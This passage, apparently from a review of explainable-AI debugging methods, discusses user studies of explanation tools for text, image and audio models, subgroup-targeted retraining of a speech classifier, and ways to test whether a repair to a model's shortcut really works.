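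The grading probably favoured DeepSeer. Two of the researchers diagnosed the five errors from the network's internal vectors and the training data, then marked the participants' answers against their own. DeepSeer displays a summary of those vectors, so its users saw much of the evidence behind the answer key. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), a study of image classifiers, grades answers more independently. Participants describe a group of pictures on which they think the model does badly, and the researchers check whether the model does worse on such a group.

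An example in the DeepSeer paper shows why explanations need this kind of check. An imaginary developer sees a label change from negative to positive at the word "quarters". The training data contain 27 positive sentences with that word and one negative, so the developer concludes that the network has learned a spurious correlation. But 92% of the training sentences were positive. A random set of 28 would contain at most one negative sentence about a third of the time, so these counts are very weak evidence of a link between "quarters" and the label.

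### Recognising the cause of an error in a picture

Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, made an image classifier easier to inspect by replacing its last layer, which used 2,048 features to score each label, with one that uses about 20 to 30. The change lowered accuracy on the ImageNet collection from 74.0% to 72.2%. For over 30% of the new model's errors, setting a single feature to zero corrected the label.

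The researchers then tested whether people could recognise the pattern behind these errors. Annotators, who did not know either label, saw a misclassified picture and synthetic images of two features: the most active one for the wrong label and the most active one for the right label. They judged that the wrong label's feature matched the picture in 71% of cases, compared with 17% for a random feature. In 60% of cases, they considered the wrong label's feature a better match than the right label's.

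So people can often see what activated the feature, at least when someone shows them the pattern to look for. The experiment did not test whether they could find the pattern themselves or suggest a fix.

The 30% figure is also weak evidence that the method can repair a model. The researchers chose the feature separately for each picture and needed the correct label to know that the change had worked. Switching the feature off for every picture could cause errors wherever it had been useful. Some of the corrections may also have been possible only because the wrong label scored just above the correct one. If the wrong label, "tree", has a logit of 4.0 and the correct label, "three", has 3.5, removing any feature that adds more than 0.5 to the difference will correct the label, whether or not the feature represents anything wrong.

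### How practitioners look for faults

For *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification* (2022), Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues watched 18 machine learning practitioners investigate an image classifier for ten bird species. They had chosen the training pictures so that the model would learn bad cues. For example, all the Gila woodpeckers appeared with a cactus, and the pine grosbeaks were red males, although the females are yellow. The participants could use a confusion matrix, attribution maps and lists of the visual properties that the model relied on.

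Two thirds of the participants found faults, and the average was 3.5 faults with a suitable correction. Some of the proposed corrections were quite specific, such as giving male and female pine grosbeaks separate labels, but nobody tested any of them. Every participant had the explanations, so the study can't show how many faults they would have found with only the pictures and the confusion matrix.

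Most participants started from the errors in the confusion matrix and did not think to look for bad cues behind correct labels unless the researchers prompted them. The classifier recognised hooded mergansers by the water around them, which caused no errors because the test pictures also contained water. A developer who works this way would miss the silences in the Pitt corpus, because they raised the test score. A partial-input test is therefore worth running even when a model makes few errors.

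The explanations also misled some people. One participant decided from a few pictures that the model relied on colour for most species, treated pictures of other species as confirmation, and stopped looking for other faults. Others assumed that if the model labelled a picture correctly, whatever the map marked was a valid cue.

*Diagnosing Failure Patterns in Large Language Models* (Beekman, 2026), a master's thesis from Delft, describes a similar study of eight practitioners working with language models that summarise or simplify scientific papers. Seven began by running the model with little or no change to learn what its ordinary output looked like. All eight combined several kinds of evidence, such as single outputs, metrics and attributions, before judging the model. Six said they compared runs to find out whether a change had made a difference.

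Participants got stuck mainly when interpreting results and when the tool made it hard to follow up an idea. Six needed outside help to interpret an unfamiliar metric or visualisation, and even when they knew what a metric measured, they did not know what to do about the result. One participant wanted to change the prompt and rerun a single bad example, but could only rerun the whole set.

These sessions included only 30 minutes of hands-on work with an unfamiliar prototype, so some of the difficulties might disappear with practice. Because Beekman did not plant a particular fault, the study describes how people investigate a model but not how often they reach the right conclusion.

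### User studies with sound

Few studies have tested explanations of audio models on people, and those discussed here did not ask participants to diagnose a model's errors. Tools for diagnosing errors do exist, such as the one presented in *A Gray Box Interpretable Visual Debugging Approach for Deep Sequence Learning Model* (2018), which lets developers edit a waveform and listen to the features a network extracts from it.

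Some studies ask people to rate explanations, which measures how plausible the explanations seem but not how faithfully they reflect the model's decision process. In *Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers*, 15 participants rated how well the extracted sound matched the part of the recording associated with the label. In *XAI-Grounded Explanation Generation for Speech Deepfake Detection* (2026), 20 people assessed 600 written explanations, knowing that every recording was fake.

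Zhang and Lim (2021), in *Towards Relatable Explainable AI with the Perceptual Process*, ran a controlled study with a network that recognises emotions in speech. They recruited 175 people online and excluded 14 who never played a recording. Participants listened to a voice and chose among eight emotions. One group had no explanations, and the other four had different kinds:

- An attribution map, drawn as a coloured bar over time, did not help people choose the right emotion.
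- Recordings of other emotions for comparison may have helped, but the difference fell short of the researchers' threshold for significance (p = 0.016, with a threshold of 0.005).
- The same recordings with a description of how they differed in six cues, such as loudness and speaking rate, clearly helped (p = 0.0007).
- All of these together did not help, although participants rated the combination as more helpful than no explanation.

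The last result is another reason to distrust ratings. The recordings and cues helped participants label voices, but that benefit may not carry over to debugging, because participants weren't explaining a model's mistakes. Hearing an angry voice can help someone recognise anger without revealing anything about how the network works.

In a smaller, earlier study, some participants objected when the map marked the gaps between words. Zhang and Lim suggest training the explanations to favour words and avoid gaps, which would match people's expectations and might increase their trust. This would be a mistake for debugging, because it could hide a model's use of the silences as a shortcut.

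### Why results from text and pictures may not carry over

A developer who suspects that a word is causing the error can search the training data for it, as the imaginary developer did with "quarters". To search for a faint hum or a clipped consonant, someone must first build a detector for it. A reader can also compare a word's meaning with the label, but may find no meaning in 50 milliseconds of noise.

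Pictures are quicker to compare than recordings, which a developer has to play one after another and remember. Nearly all participants in Balayn and colleagues' study preferred visual explanations, partly because they could glance over several at once. Developers can view spectrograms side by side, but reading them takes training. Das and Hitzler note that many explanations of audio models still consist of pictures or numbers.

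People also hear some cues better than others. When Zhang and Lim asked how two voices differed, participants judged speaking rate and shrillness most accurately, and pauses and pitch variation least accurately. A listener could therefore reject an explanation that correctly names pitch variation as the cause of an error. Anyone can see that a cactus in an image isn't part of a woodpecker, but the equivalent fault in a recording may be a difference in microphones that few people would notice.

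A blind test like the one suggested for planted shortcuts could show whether explanations help people work out why a model mislabeled a particular recording. Researchers could add a hum that makes the model label "tree" as "three" in some recordings, and weaken the first consonant in others. An additional group of developers could get a tool for altering the sound instead of attribution maps.

### Collecting speech for weak subgroups

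Some direct evidence about repair comes from speech. In *Assessing Speech Model Performance*, Koudounas, Pastor and Baralis used their subgroup search to decide which recordings to add to the training data. They set aside a fifth of the training recordings in Fluent Speech Commands, the collection of smart-home instructions, and trained wav2vec 2.0 on the rest. They then used a validation set to find the subgroups with the lowest accuracy. They added the set-aside recordings that belonged to the worst two to five subgroups, trained the model again and measured its accuracy on a separate test set.

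They compared this with adding the same number of random recordings, and with adding recordings from weak clusters of similar-sounding speech. The original model was 91.58% accurate. The table gives accuracy after retraining, in per cent.

| Recordings added | Random | Weak clusters | Weak subgroups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 226 | 92.56 | 89.77 | 96.55 |
| 382 | 94.13 | 90.03 | 93.62 |
| 422 | 92.64 | 87.72 | 95.16 |
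| 509 | 91.48 | 91.44 | 94.12 |

Adding 226 recordings from the two weakest subgroups cut the error rate from 8.4% to 3.5%. Subgroup selection had the highest accuracy in three of the four comparisons, so the paper's claim of consistently superior results is slightly too strong. Selecting recordings by cluster always made the model less accurate, so adding more speech from a weak area can do harm.

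Accuracy on weak subgroups also improved. The original model was about 21% accurate on its worst subgroup, 70 points below its overall accuracy. Accuracy on the worst subgroup was about 56% with 226 targeted recordings and about 40% with 226 random ones, so more than half of the improvement came without targeting. These figures may describe different subgroups, because the worst subgroup can differ between models.

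Adding the whole reserve of 4,606 recordings gave an accuracy of only 93.42%, while adding just 226 of them gave 96.55%. Perhaps the difficult recordings had more influence when they were added without thousands of easy ones. Training may also vary more than the published margins suggest. Adding the third subgroup lowered accuracy by 2.9 points, although the margins for the results before and after were only 0.08 and 0.29.

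All the added recordings came from the same collection as the original training data. The experiment shows that choosing recordings by subgroup can work better than choosing at random, but not that the retrained model would do better in other homes or with other microphones. Koudounas and colleagues also report averages over the 10, 20 and 50 worst subgroups, but these averages can improve while accuracy falls in some of the subgroups.

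### Switching off features by hand

Instead of adding data, people can remove what they consider a bad cue from the model. Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020), in *FIND*, tested this on small convolutional networks that classify text. Each network computed 30 features f and combined them with weights W and constants b to get the probabilities p of the labels. For every feature, the researchers displayed the phrases that activated it most, and ten online workers chose the label that these phrases suited. If the majority disagreed with the way the network used the feature, the researchers switched it off:

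p = softmax((W ⊙ Q)f + b)

Here Q is a matrix with zeros in the columns of the disabled features and ones everywhere else. They then retrained W and b on the original data and left the rest of the network unchanged.

One network, trained to distinguish Christian from atheist messages in an online discussion group, had learned to treat the names of frequent writers, such as "Keith", as signs of atheism. Based on the workers' answers, the researchers disabled about 14 of the 30 features. This lowered the F1 score on messages from the same source from 0.853 to 0.828, but raised it on web pages about the two subjects from 0.731 to 0.799. A developer who tested only on the messages would have rejected a useful repair.

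Following the workers' answers had opposite effects in two other networks. It reduced the differences in error rates between men and women in a network that labelled biographies as those of surgeons or nurses, but increased them in a detector of abusive language. Many of the detector's features responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women, and the workers kept these features because the phrases suited the label "abusive". When one annotator disabled every feature that involved words about gender, most of the measured differences shrank, but the F1 score on the original dataset fell by 4%.

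In a separate experiment, disabling the ten features that people rated highest hurt the networks much more than disabling the ten they rated lowest, so the ratings were informative. The method worked less well for recurrent networks, perhaps because the displayed phrases described their features poorly. Speech encoders would probably pose the same problem, because people would have to judge a feature from short sounds. They also have far more than 30 features. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues point out that even BERT's 768 features would take a lot of work to inspect.

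### How to test a repair

Developers need to test a repair on data from another source. In the invented hospital where hum accompanied illness, a classifier that relied on the hum was right 95% of the time, but in the clinic it was right only 50% of the time. Suppose the developers retrain it to use only slurred consonants, which indicate the illness correctly 80% of the time. Its accuracy falls by 15 points in the hospital and rises by 30 in the clinic. Accuracy also fell when Liu and colleagues denoised the Pitt recordings. That drop could likewise be part of an improvement, but only recordings from elsewhere could confirm it.

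The developers should also test the affected subgroup separately and check that no other group got worse. Steering Whisper away from invented speech, for example, greatly increased its errors in Chinese. Overall accuracy can hide such damage. Here is an invented test of a repair that should stop the spoken-command classifier from confusing "tree" with "three" when there is a hum:

| Test recordings | Errors corrected | New errors | z |
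|---|---|---|---|
| "Tree" with hum (200) | 40 | 5 | 5.2 |
| Quiet speakers (300) | 4 | 16 | −2.7 |
| All others (500) | 12 | 10 | 0.4 |

Overall accuracy rises by 2.5 points, although the classifier now makes 12 more errors on quiet speakers. The last column compares the corrected errors F with the new errors B:

z = (F − B)/√(F + B)

A z above about 2 or below about −2 is unlikely to be due to chance, though a developer who checks many groups needs a stricter limit. A z near 0 doesn't prove that a group is safe. In a group of 50 recordings with one corrected error and three new ones, z is only −1, but accuracy has fallen by 4 points. The developer may need more recordings from small groups to rule out serious harm.

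The cue itself needs another test, because a repair can reverse a shortcut instead of removing it. Wong and colleagues examined a toxic-comment detector that other researchers had retrained to stop it treating words for religions and nationalities as signs of toxicity. They found that it now treated those words as signs of harmless text. When they added "christianity" to comments that their version of the model had correctly labelled toxic, the label changed 74% of the time. With the model's original last layer, the same comments were labelled non-toxic 62% of the time. Heavy augmentation had a similar effect on one fake-speech detector, which began to reject genuine recordings that opened with a long silence. The developers should therefore add the hum to recordings of both "tree" and "three" and look for label changes in either direction.

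Retraining changes some labels even without a repair, so the developers should also retrain the classifier several times on the old data for comparison. If the repair adds recordings, they should do the same with an equal number of random recordings added to the old data. If they try several repairs and keep the best, they should test it once more on recordings they didn't use to choose it, because some of its lead is probably due to luck.
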